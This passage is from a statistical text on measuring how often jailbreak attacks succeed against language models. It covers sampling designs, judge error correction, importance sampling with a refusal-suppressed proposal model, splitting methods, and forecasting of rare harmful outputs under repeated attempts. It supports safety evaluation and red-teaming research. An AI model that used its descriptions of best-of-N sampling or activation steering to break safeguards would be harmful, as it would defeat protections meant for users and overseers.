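Here t is 0.0024 and y is 0.167, so the evaluator subtracts 4.42. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) derives the same shift from Bayes' rule. The log odds of success in the sample equal the log odds in the full data plus the logarithm of the chance of keeping a success divided by the chance of keeping a refusal. The evaluator kept every success and one refusal in 83, so the ratio is 83 and its logarithm is 4.42. If the uncorrected model gives an attempt a 50% chance of success, the corrected figure is 1.2%. The correction does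 not change AUROC.

Precision needs a similar correction. At the earlier threshold, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, the evaluator would expect to flag 9.6 successes and three refusals in the sample, an apparent precision of 76%. Each sampled refusal represents 83 in the full data, so the three flagged refusals become 249 false alarms and precision falls to 3.7%, the same as in the full data.

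The weights remove the bias but leave a lot of uncertainty. With three flagged refusals in a sample of 60, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the FPR is 1.0% to 13.9%, so the precision could be from about 1.4% to 16%. If the true FPR is 1%, there is a 55% chance that the sample contains no flagged refusals, and the weighted estimate of precision would then be 100%.

The intercept correction also assumes that the logistic model has the right form. Fithian and Hastie illustrate the problem with a hypothetical disease. Half the population eats oatmeal, which raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A model that leaves out this interaction, fitted to the whole population, estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4.0. Fitted to equal numbers of cases and controls, the same model gives 0.44, so oatmeal appears to be protective.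 Balancing the classes gives the low-risk majority more influence on the fit, and changing the intercept afterwards cannot undo that. A linear probe could make the same error if some activation were associated with success in role-play attacks and failure in all others.

Weighting each sampled refusal by 83 during fitting avoids this reversal in large samples, because the weighted sample has the same mix as the full data. King and Zeng usually prefer weighting when the base rate is known. Weighting is slightly less efficient if the model is correct. The standard errors that ordinary software reports are also badly biased, so the evaluator needs a corrected formula.

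Fithian and Hastie's own method is more likely to keep attempts that a preliminary model predicts badly. If that model gives an attempt a 30% chance of success, the method keeps it with a probability of 30% if it was refused and 70% if it succeeded. When the model is correct, the estimates have twice the variance of a fit to the full data. Multiplying the sampling probabilities by five reduces the extra variance to 20%. The basic version is a poor choice with 12 successes, because doubling the variance is like losing six of them. A preliminary model trained on so few successes would also be a poor guide to which attempts to keep.

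*Mastering Rare Event Analysis* (2024) describes a two-step version that keeps every event. The first step fits a weighted regression to the events and a uniform sample of non-events. The second step draws a more informative sample of non-events and fits again. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) shows that adjusting each case's log odds can be more efficient than weighting when some non-events are more likely to be sampled than others.

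### Copies, synthetic successes and class weights

Many researchers balance the classes by adding positives instead of dropping negatives. If each of the 12 successes appeared 416 times, the data would contain 4,992 successes, about as many as refusals. The AUROC would stay the same because every copy has the same score as its original. But the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.004 instead of 0.077 because it would treat the copies as independent successes.

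Copying successes does more harm when it is done before the data are split for cross-validation, because copies of one success can end up in both the training and test folds. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE, a popular balancing method, resample the whole data set before splitting it.

SMOTE creates synthetic examples instead of exact copies. It takes a success x_i, picks another success x_j from the five most similar ones, and places a new point at a random position on the line between them:

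x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

Twelve successes provide at most 60 such lines. Even in a layer with 4,096 activations, the synthetic points vary in at most 11 independent directions, because they are all mixtures of the same 12 points. If none of the 12 came from a particular family of attacks, SMOTE cannot show what a success from that family would look like.

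Intharah and colleagues found that in papers proposing new variants of SMOTE, the variant beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use a strong learner and tune the threshold. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients. Compared with training on the original data, copying events lowered AUROC by 0.002, dropping non-events lowered it by 0.004, and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01. The predicted probabilities also became less accurate. The data set with the fewest events had about 180, so the study does not show what happens with a dozen.

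*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to SMOTE. On five public data sets, SMOTE only slightly worsened calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, and its gains in discrimination usually outweighed the loss. Dropping negatives was much more harmful, raising the average calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395 on a data set with 70 negatives per positive. An analytic correction for the changed base rate repaired that damage but not SMOTE's, which also changes what the positives look like.

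A separate recalibration step cut the error by up to 66%, but Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the probabilities. Recalibration is especially hard in the running example because it would use up some of the 12 successes.

Class weights affect the fit in the same way as copying the successes but do not enlarge the data set. Giving each success a weight of 416 multiplies the predicted odds by about 416, so an attempt with a true 0.24% chance of success gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true 1% chance gets 81%. Subtracting ln 416, or 6.03, from the intercept roughly corrects the probabilities if the model has the right form. An evaluator who only wants to flag more successes can lower the threshold of an unweighted model, which does not change its probabilities.

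### Making more attempts where successes are likely

None of these methods produces a new success. To get more from the same number of attempts, an evaluator can concentrate on attacks that work more often and then correct the overall rate. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the planned attempts into groups, called strata, and chooses how many to make in each. The overall success rate is the average of the strata's rates, weighted by their shares (W) of the intended mix:

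overall rate = W_A × p_A + W_B × p_B

Suppose the intended mix is 90% static obfuscation (stratum A) and 10% persuasion (stratum B). In the running example, 2 of the 4,500 attempts in A succeeded and 10 of the 500 in B, so the rates are 0.044% and 2%. If these are the true rates, the evaluator can calculate how well other divisions of the 5,000 attempts would work:

| Attempts in A and B | Expected successes | Relative standard error of the overall rate |
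|---|---|---|
| 4,500 and 500 (proportional) | 12 | 29% |
| 2,877 and 2,123 (Neyman) | 44 | 19% |
| 2,500 and 2,500 (equal) | 51 | 20% |
| 500 and 4,500 | 90 | 36% |

Neyman allocation makes the number of attempts in each stratum proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), which gives the smallest standard error for a fixed total number of attempts. Here it is as precise as a simple random sample of about 11,000 attempts. An equal split is almost as precise and needs no estimate of the rates. The allocation in the last row produces the most successes but the least precise overall rate, because 500 attempts are too few to measure the large stratum's success rate well.

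The evaluator has to use the weights, because dividing 44 successes by 5,000 attempts would give about 0.9%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly all the successes come from the smaller stratum, so a probe trained on them would learn mostly about persuasion. For estimating the overall rate, the 44 successes carry only as much information as 26 from a random sample.

The weights are valid only if every attempt in the intended mix had a known, non-zero chance of selection. For each attack in the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues tried a range of documented settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, then kept the settings with the highest ASR. This is a reasonable way to test strong attacks, but they did not draw the settings at random, so no weights can turn their ASR into a rate for typical settings.

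Evaluators rarely know the rates before they start, so they can use adaptive allocation, making attempts in batches and using the results of each batch to plan the next. Adaptive allocation can bias the estimate. Suppose an evaluator makes 500 attempts in stratum A and continues with another 2,000 only if at least one succeeds. At a true rate of 0.044%, the first batch contains no successes 80% of the time, which leaves the estimate at zero. Over many evaluations, the estimate averages 36% of the true rate. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using the first batch only to plan the second, making some attempts in every stratum in the second batch, and estimating the rate from that batch alone.

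### Stopping after a set number of successes

An evaluator can also fix the number of successes in advance and continue until they occur, a design called inverse sampling. If the kth success arrives on attempt N, an unbiased estimate of the success rate is:

estimated rate = (k − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

If the twelfth success arrived on attempt 5,000, the unbiased estimate would be 11 ÷ 4,999, or 0.22%. The obvious estimate, 12 ÷ 5,000, would be about 9% too high on average, because the evaluation always ends on a success. If the evaluation stops at the first success (k = 1), the unbiased estimate is of little use, because it is zero unless the first attempt succeeds.

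Inverse sampling makes the precision predictable but not the number of attempts. When successes are rare, the relative standard error after k successes is about 1/√(k − 2) whatever the true rate, or 32% for 12 successes. At a rate of 0.24%, reaching 12 successes takes 5,000 attempts on average, but it could take as few as 2,600 or as many as 8,200. If the true rate is zero, the evaluation never ends, so the evaluator should set a maximum number of attempts. If testing reaches that maximum with fewer than k successes, using the ordinary estimate, successes divided by attempts, keeps the procedure unbiased.

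The attempts must come in random order from a fixed mix. An evaluator who tried all the persuasion attacks first would reach 12 successes much sooner and overestimate the rate for the full mix.

### Several responses to each request

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Beyer and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing models with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Repeating a request under greedy decoding produces essentially the same response each time. Deployed chatbots seldom use greedy decoding, and a model that looks robust under it may still give harmful answers under normal sampling. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several responses under realistic settings and judging each one separately.

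Luo and Gowda tested this approach in April 2026 with requests from JailbreakBench and four models, including two small Qwen models. They collected one to five responses per request, labelled them with simple rules, and counted a request as broken if any response was harmful. The share of broken requests rose with the number of responses, mostly over the first few. They recommend about three responses per request and conclude that testing with a single response systematically underestimates a model's vulnerability.

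That holds for the share of requests that would succeed at least once in several tries, but not for the success rate per attempt, which can be estimated without bias from one response per request. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to distinguish between these two kinds of result.

The advice to stop at three responses per request may not suit a well-defended model. If every response had a 0.24% chance of success, the expected share of requests with at least one success would rise almost steadily, from 0.24% after one response to 0.72% after three and 1.19% after five. Returns diminish this early only if some requests succeed easily and the rest hardly ever do. Luo and Gowda's Gemma results contained only four successes at three responses per request, too few to show where the increase levels off.

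Sampling several responses to each request lets the evaluator record a success rate instead of a yes-or-no label. If a request succeeds 30% of the time, a single response would be labeled a refusal 70% of the time, but the chance of seeing no success in ten responses is only 3%. A probe that uses activations from before the response begins can at best predict how likely a request is to succeed, and three successes in ten responses measure that likelihood better than a single label does. Logistic regression can use these counts directly.

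For the overall success rate, new requests are more useful than extra responses to old ones. If responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.56, as in the earlier example where all 12 successes came from two requests, the same 5,000 responses give very different effective sample sizes:

| Requests | Responses to each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 2,500 | 2 | about 3,200 |
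| 500 | 10 | about 830 |

Extra responses become worthwhile when new requests are expensive to write and check. For a fixed budget and a correlation of ρ, the most precise estimate of the overall rate comes from approximately this many responses per request:

√[(cost of a new request ÷ cost of a response) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

If a new request costs as much as 20 responses, the best number of responses per request is four when ρ is 0.56 and 22 when ρ is 0.04. More responses per request are also better when the evaluator cares about a particular set of requests, such as a fixed list of the most dangerous ones.

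A compromise is to try each request once, then retest the requests that succeeded and a random sample of the others. The evaluator should exclude the original successes from the new success rates. Suppose all 5,000 requests had the same 0.24% chance of success, and 12 succeeded. Those 12 would be no more likely than the rest to succeed on a new attempt, and 50 new responses to each would produce only about one or two successes in total. Including the original success would give each of the 12 a rate of at least 1 in 51, or about 2%.

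### Matching attacked and plain requests

Sending each request with and without an attack, as Maple and colleagues did, prevents differences between requests from distorting the comparison. The smaller of the two samples limits the precision of the result. Their benchmark has 24 plain requests per hazard, the smallest sample in the procedure, and they plan to add more. Trying more attacks on the same 24 requests would improve precision less than adding requests, because the results would still depend on those 24.

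In the running example, sending plain versions of all 5,000 requests would double the number of attempts. The evaluator could start with the 12 requests that succeeded and check whether the model also answers them without an attack. The evaluator also needs a random sample of the refused requests, because an attack can prevent a harmful answer as well as cause one. Suppose the evaluator sends plain versions of 500 randomly chosen refused requests and three succeed. Each sampled request represents about ten refused requests, so the attacks may have prevented about 30 successes, more than the 12 seen with the attacks.

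Matching can also remove shortcuts from a probe's training data. If the evaluator compares each success only with refusals under the same attack template, the probe cannot do well just by recognising the template. The matched result measures how well the probe ranks attempts within a template, which may differ from how well it ranks all attempts, as it did in Luo and colleagues' study. There may also be too few suitable refusals. If the 12 successes came from two requests with ten attempts each, only eight refusals would be available for matching on the request.

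### Cheap labels for every response and human labels for some

In two-phase labelling, an inexpensive judge labels every response, and people then check all the labelled successes and a random sample of the labelled refusals. The estimated number of successes is:

confirmed successes + (labelled refusals ÷ refusals checked) × successes found among those checked

For the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% FPR, people would read 61 labelled successes and confirm about 11. If they also read 500 of the 4,939 labelled refusals, each success found there would count as 9.9. They would most likely find none and estimate 11 successes, or 0.22%. If they found one, the estimate would rise to about 21, or 0.42%. The estimate is right on average, but sampling the refusals adds a standard error of about 3.3 successes, nearly as much as the chance variation in the 12 successes.

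The evaluator can improve the sample by first reading the responses where missed successes are most likely. Suppose a second judge flags 139 of the labelled refusals, and these contain, on average, 1.0 of the 1.2 successes the first judge is expected to have missed. Reading all 139 and a random 361 of the remaining 4,800 means reading the same number of responses as before, but it reduces the added standard error from 3.3 to 1.6. The random sample is still necessary because it is the only way to find successes that both judges miss.

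Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should check the judge by hand on about 100 examples. A random 100 from the running example would contain, on average, about one labelled success and 0.24 true successes. Reading all 61 labelled successes and 39 of the labelled refusals would be a better use of the same effort.

A Rogan-Gladen correction based on other data requires the judge's error rates on that data to hold on the evaluation too, whereas two-phase labelling measures them on the evaluation itself. These error rates can be large. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues tested their judge on 859 human-labelled responses to 15 requests, using ten attacks and twelve models. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

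Those error rates cannot apply to the benchmark's results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of harmful ones would label at least 37.9% of any set harmful, but the benchmark's unsafe share was only 18.65% under attack. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give an impossible success rate of −42%. The test set probably contained harder responses than the benchmark. Human labels for a random sample of the benchmark's responses would have given applicable error rates.

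### Successes from weaker models and stronger attacks

An evaluator who needs more successes could test a model with weaker defenses, use stronger attacks or raise the temperature, a setting that makes responses more random. But these successes come from a different population, so they can't be used to estimate the original success rate. A hundred successes against a weak model, for example, don't show how often attacks work on a strong one. Higher temperatures have the same problem unless the evaluator can calculate how much they changed the probability of each response and correct for it, as importance sampling does.

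Borrowed successes may still help to train a probe, but the refusals they are compared with have to come from the same source. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the general population, because the patients have also sought care and received the right tests. If the successes came from a weak model and the refusals from a strong one, a classifier could separate them perfectly by recognising each model's style. The evaluator should take both from the weak model, using the same attacks and settings.

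Even then, the probe may not transfer. Luo and Gowda trained text classifiers on one model's responses and tested them on another's. A classifier trained on the smaller Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.95 on the larger one. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.82 for a classifier trained on distilgpt2 and 0.52 for one trained on the smaller Qwen model. If the Gemma test used the four successes reported elsewhere in the study, the two Gemma figures have standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.15, so they are weak evidence that distilgpt2 is the better source of training data. Training on successes from stronger attacks against the same model avoids the change of model, but the attacks still differ, and Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on unfamiliar attacks.

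The way a judge labels responses can also change between populations. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between the attack success rates based on their labels varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. The gap differed even among four models derived from the same original. Some borrowed successes may therefore be judge errors that would not occur on the target model.

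The evaluator can test whether borrowed data are useful by training the probe only on them and keeping all 12 real successes for the final test. If the probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on the weaker model and 0.60 on the target, the target AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.09. The drop would then be too large to attribute to chance, but a drop to 0.80 could easily be due to chance.

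## Estimating success rates too low to observe directly

An evaluator can estimate a model's success rate from successes against a weaker model by weighting each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the weaker one. Several research groups now use this method, called importance sampling, to estimate rates that would take millions of attempts to observe. Others build responses in stages and devote more computation to the promising ones, or extrapolate from tests in which successes are common.

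### The cost of plain sampling

In plain sampling, the evaluator makes n attempts and divides the successes by n. Solving the earlier formula for the relative standard error, √((1 − p) ÷ (np)), gives the number of attempts needed for a relative error of e at a true rate of p:

n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²)

Estimating a success rate of one in 100,000 with a 10% relative error takes about 10 million attempts, and estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 100 billion. If the rate is one in 100,000, an evaluator who makes only 5,000 attempts will see no successes 95% of the time. As Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the observed success rate is then almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a true rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

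Success rates too low to observe directly still matter when a model has many users. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times if a billion people run AI agents continuously.

A success can be rare because the model seldom gives a harmful answer to a particular request, or because few requests ever lead to one. Yang and colleagues fix the request and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces the rare event. Wu and Hilton estimate how often randomly drawn inputs produce it when the model always outputs its most probable next token. These are different probabilities, so a report has to state which one it estimates.

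*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models answer harmful requests when the same request is repeated many times. The study sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. With one response per request under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the responses counted as harmful may be judge errors, which also accumulate over repeated attempts.

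### How importance sampling works

The evaluator draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful response then counts as a fraction of a success:

weight = probability under the target model ÷ probability under the proposal

estimated rate = sum of the weights of the harmful responses ÷ number of responses drawn

Suppose the target model gives two kinds of harmful answer to a request, with a combined rate of one in 100,000, and the proposal gives each kind 10% of the time.

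| Response | Target | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind A | 8 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.00008 |
| Harmful, kind B | 2 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.00002 |
| Refusal | 99.999% | 80% | not counted |

In 1,000 responses from the proposal, the evaluator expects 100 of each harmful kind. With those counts, the estimate is (100 × 0.00008 + 100 × 0.00002) ÷ 1,000, or 0.00001, which is the true rate. Its relative standard error is 7.6%, and plain sampling would need about 17 million responses to be as precise.

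The savings depend on how well the proposal covers the target's harmful answers. Suppose a different proposal gives kind B 19.99% of the time and kind A only 0.01%. It produces just as many harmful responses, but 90% of evaluations with 1,000 responses will contain no kind A. In those evaluations, the estimate is about 0.000002, a fifth of the true rate. When a single kind A response appears, its weight is 0.08, and the estimate jumps to about eight times the true rate. The average over many evaluations is still correct, but almost no single evaluation comes close to the true rate. If the proposal could never produce kind A, the estimate would stay at a fifth of the true rate however many responses the evaluator drew.

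Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It is hard to detect from the results because the standard error and the effective sample size can't reflect weights that the evaluator has not yet seen. In the evaluations that miss kind A, the usual formula gives a relative standard error of about 6%. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it would be 200, the number of harmful responses, because all the observed weights are equal.

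Long responses make the weights less stable. A model generates text one token at a time, so a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio were 1.05, a 200-token response would have a weight of about 17,000.

### Using a less safe version of the same model

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by shifting the target model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. To keep the proposal close to the target, they can mix in some of the target's probabilities at each token, and they can let the target finish the response after a set number of tokens. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for every request.

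Mixing ensures that the proposal can produce anything the target can, so the estimate is unbiased, but it does little to limit the weights. If the target supplies 10% of the mixture at every token, the ratio of target to proposal probability cannot exceed 10 for any single token, but the product of these ratios over 100 tokens can be as large as 10¹⁰⁰. A stronger shift makes harmful responses more frequent but takes the proposal further from the target. Angell and colleagues found that the settings they had selected gave the smallest errors for every model tested.

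Angell and colleagues' estimates generally matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Their reference for each request was a plain sample of 10,000 responses, which is enough to check a rate of 1% but not one of 0.001%. At the lower rate, 10,000 responses have about a 10% chance of including a success, and the reference would then be at least ten times too high. They left out requests whose reference was zero, and they acknowledge that the reference is less reliable at very low rates. One of their estimates, for a request to the model Phi-4, was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low for any feasible amount of plain sampling to confirm.

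Yang and colleagues tested their estimates for much rarer events against independently estimated probabilities. They create their proposal distribution by adjusting the model's weights, using a signal that gives partial credit for getting close to the event. Their training therefore needs no examples of the event itself, unlike the method of Angell and colleagues. They also apply a penalty to keep the proposal close to the original model, and adjust the penalty's strength according to the effective sample size.

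They tried this on more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For events that depend on whether particular tokens appear, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Estimates this rough can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but they can't show that a new safeguard halved the rate.

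### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods divide a rare event into a series of more common steps. If reaching the event means passing five stages, and 10% of the cases that reach each stage pass it, the overall probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An evaluator can estimate each 10% separately by copying the cases that passed the previous stage and letting the copies continue at random. Ideally, with independent estimates at each stage, 4,500 cases per stage give a relative error of 10%. That is 22,500 cases in total, while plain sampling needs 10 million for the same error.

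The evaluator needs a score that measures how close each case is to the rare event. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), the event is that a small language model gives a particular token the highest probability of coming next. The score is that token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, which is negative until the event occurs. The method starts with a population of activations from the model's last layer, discards those that score below a threshold, copies the rest and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round.

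Parulekar and Liu tested models with one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They took the reference probabilities from Wu and Hilton, who had run 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight input distributions. Even these reference probabilities are noisy at the low end, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that many inputs, which gives a relative error of 48%.

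Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu's method avoided most of these zeros, but it is biased because its random moves follow a distribution fitted to the activations, which only approximates the activations that real inputs produce. An older method, which recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method had smaller errors when overestimates and underestimates counted equally on a logarithmic scale, but the older method did better when underestimates counted much more. A developer who mainly fears missing a dangerous failure might therefore prefer the older method.

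The events in this test were single tokens, while a successful jailbreak depends on the meaning of a whole response. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to complete responses. The method generates many responses in parallel, pauses at fixed points, and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the event. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, weighted so that the group's total probability stays the same.

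Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 98 look like refusals and two look promising. The evaluator continues 50 copies from each group. Each copy from the refusal group has a weight of 0.98 ÷ 50, or 0.0196, and each copy from the promising group has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 50, or 0.0004. If six promising copies end as successes and no others do, the estimated success rate is 6 × 0.0004, or 0.24%.

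All the text comes from the original model, so the evaluator doesn't need to build a proposal distribution. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but poor groups make it imprecise. Liu and colleagues got the best results when they grouped responses by the model's internal activations at first and by a harmfulness score later, because the score is not very informative when a response has barely begun.

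### How reliable a single estimate is

In their main test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produced a rare toxic continuation. They first drew 1,048,576 direct samples to get a reference rate. The continuation appeared about 13 times, or 1.24 times per 100,000 samples. They then gave each method 14,336 samples and repeated the procedure 40 times. The competing methods included that of Angell and colleagues and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, an earlier method that trains a guide to steer unfinished responses towards the rare event.

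The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the single-run estimates, per 100,000 responses. The last column is the variance of plain sampling, calculated from the reference rate, divided by the variance of these estimates. A value of 2 means plain sampling would need twice as many samples for the same precision.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
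| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The best version of the weighted ensemble was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but its standard deviation was larger than the rate itself, so a developer who ran it once could easily get an estimate far from the true rate. The mean of 40 such runs has a relative standard error of about 25%, and the reference has one of about 28%. These errors are too large for much to be learned from the comparison Liu and colleagues emphasise, in which the ensemble's mean was within 4.2% of the reference and that of twisted sequential Monte Carlo was within 10.5%. They also tried many combinations of layers and switching points, which makes the best result look somewhat better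 than it would on new data.

Both competitors did worse than plain sampling here, although Angell and colleagues reported savings of 10 to 20 times on their own tests. Those tests used different models and events, and a proposal that suits one request may fit another badly. The effective sample size did not indicate the poor performance, since it was about 750 for both Angell and colleagues' method and the best weighted ensemble.

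Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run and 10,000 direct samples as a reference. For one category the reference rate was 0.25%, nearly the same as in the running example. Over five runs, the weighted ensemble averaged 0.31% and the method of Angell and colleagues averaged 0.57%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no successes. Plain sampling can still measure rates this low, so the test gives little evidence about how the methods would perform at a rate of one in a million.

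The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of success changes. Liu and colleagues reused story samples after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. One version of the weighted ensemble gave 28.5 from its old samples, while Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1. A proposal designed for the narrower definition seldom produces the newly included responses. An evaluator who revises the judging criteria would have to build a new proposal each time.

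### Requests that differ in difficulty

A precise success rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict how many requests will succeed at least once over many attempts, because that depends on how the risk is spread over the requests. Suppose again that the running example has 500 requests. The table shows three ways their success rates could average 0.24% and, for each, the expected share of requests with at least one success after repeated independent attempts.

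| Success rates of the 500 requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.24% | 0.24% | 2.4% | 21% | 91% |
| 50 at 2.4%, the rest at zero | 0.24% | 2.2% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 2 at 60%, the rest at zero | 0.24% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Repeated attempts eventually break nearly all requests if each one is slightly vulnerable, but if the risk is concentrated in some of them, the share broken stops rising once attempts on those have succeeded.

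Ten attempts per request can identify the third case but can hardly distinguish the first two. If the 12 successes fell on 12 different requests, that would be only weak evidence that all the requests are equally vulnerable. Given 12 successes, this pattern would occur 89% of the time in the first case and 27% of the time in the second. It would therefore favour the first case by a factor of only about three, although the two cases differ ninefold after 1,000 attempts.

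### Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this spread and use it to predict the effect of further attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They fit both to the number of successes on each request. For large N, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N attempts is then proportional to N^(−α). If ASR@N is the share with at least one success in N attempts, the prediction from n attempts is:

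ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. It used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000, the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The usual approach, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. That approach assigns a rate of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, so its predicted ASR@1000 cannot exceed the share of requests with at least one success in those 100.

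They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the spelling of a request worked less often on the first attempt than a trained suffix generator, but had succeeded on more of the requests by the fifteenth.

The attacks in these tests often worked, with measured ASR@1000 ranging from 72% to 100%, so the accuracy of 1.66 points may not hold for a model that refuses almost everything. In the running example, the prediction depends almost entirely on which requests the 12 successes happened to fall on. If they fell on 12 different requests, a fitted Beta distribution would predict about 91% after 1,000 attempts. If they fell on two requests, six on each, a Beta distribution with the matching correlation of 0.56 would predict about 1.5%.

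The Beta assumption also implies that every request eventually succeeds, because the distribution gives no request a success rate of exactly zero. If a tenth of the requests could never succeed, the true share of requests with at least one success would level off at 90% while the predicted share kept rising. This error would be smaller in a projection from 100 attempts to 1,000 than in one from 100 to a million. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these does. SABER's predictions also include any responses the judge wrongly counts as successes, which accumulate with repeated attempts.

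SABER needs only the counts of successes, so outside testers can use it on a closed model. Importance sampling requires the probabilities of the generated tokens under both models, and Angell and colleagues' version also requires access to the target's weights.

### Extrapolating to the riskiest requests

A deployed model receives far more requests than any evaluation contains, and a few of them may be much riskier than anything tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky the worst of these requests will be. They first measure each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

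The highest values in many distributions follow a simple pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each request's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that reach each one. Extending the line gives the score that one request in 100,000 should reach. Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have a probability of at least one in a million and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third each time the share of requests shrinks tenfold, the riskiest 0.01% will have a probability of at least 0.2% and the riskiest 0.001% at least 1.7%.

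Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the first method's average error covers the same forecasts as its 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a single unusual request can change the forecast considerably.

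The forecasts also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one chosen harmful sentence or keyword, because direct sampling required too much compute. Angell and colleagues object that these outputs are only a proxy for harm, and propose their own estimates instead.

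They tried this on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest, and report that the predictions were reliable. But they split the requests at random, and each original request had 25 rewordings, so most requests in the second group came from the same originals as requests in the first. This makes the task easier than predicting the risk of unfamiliar requests.

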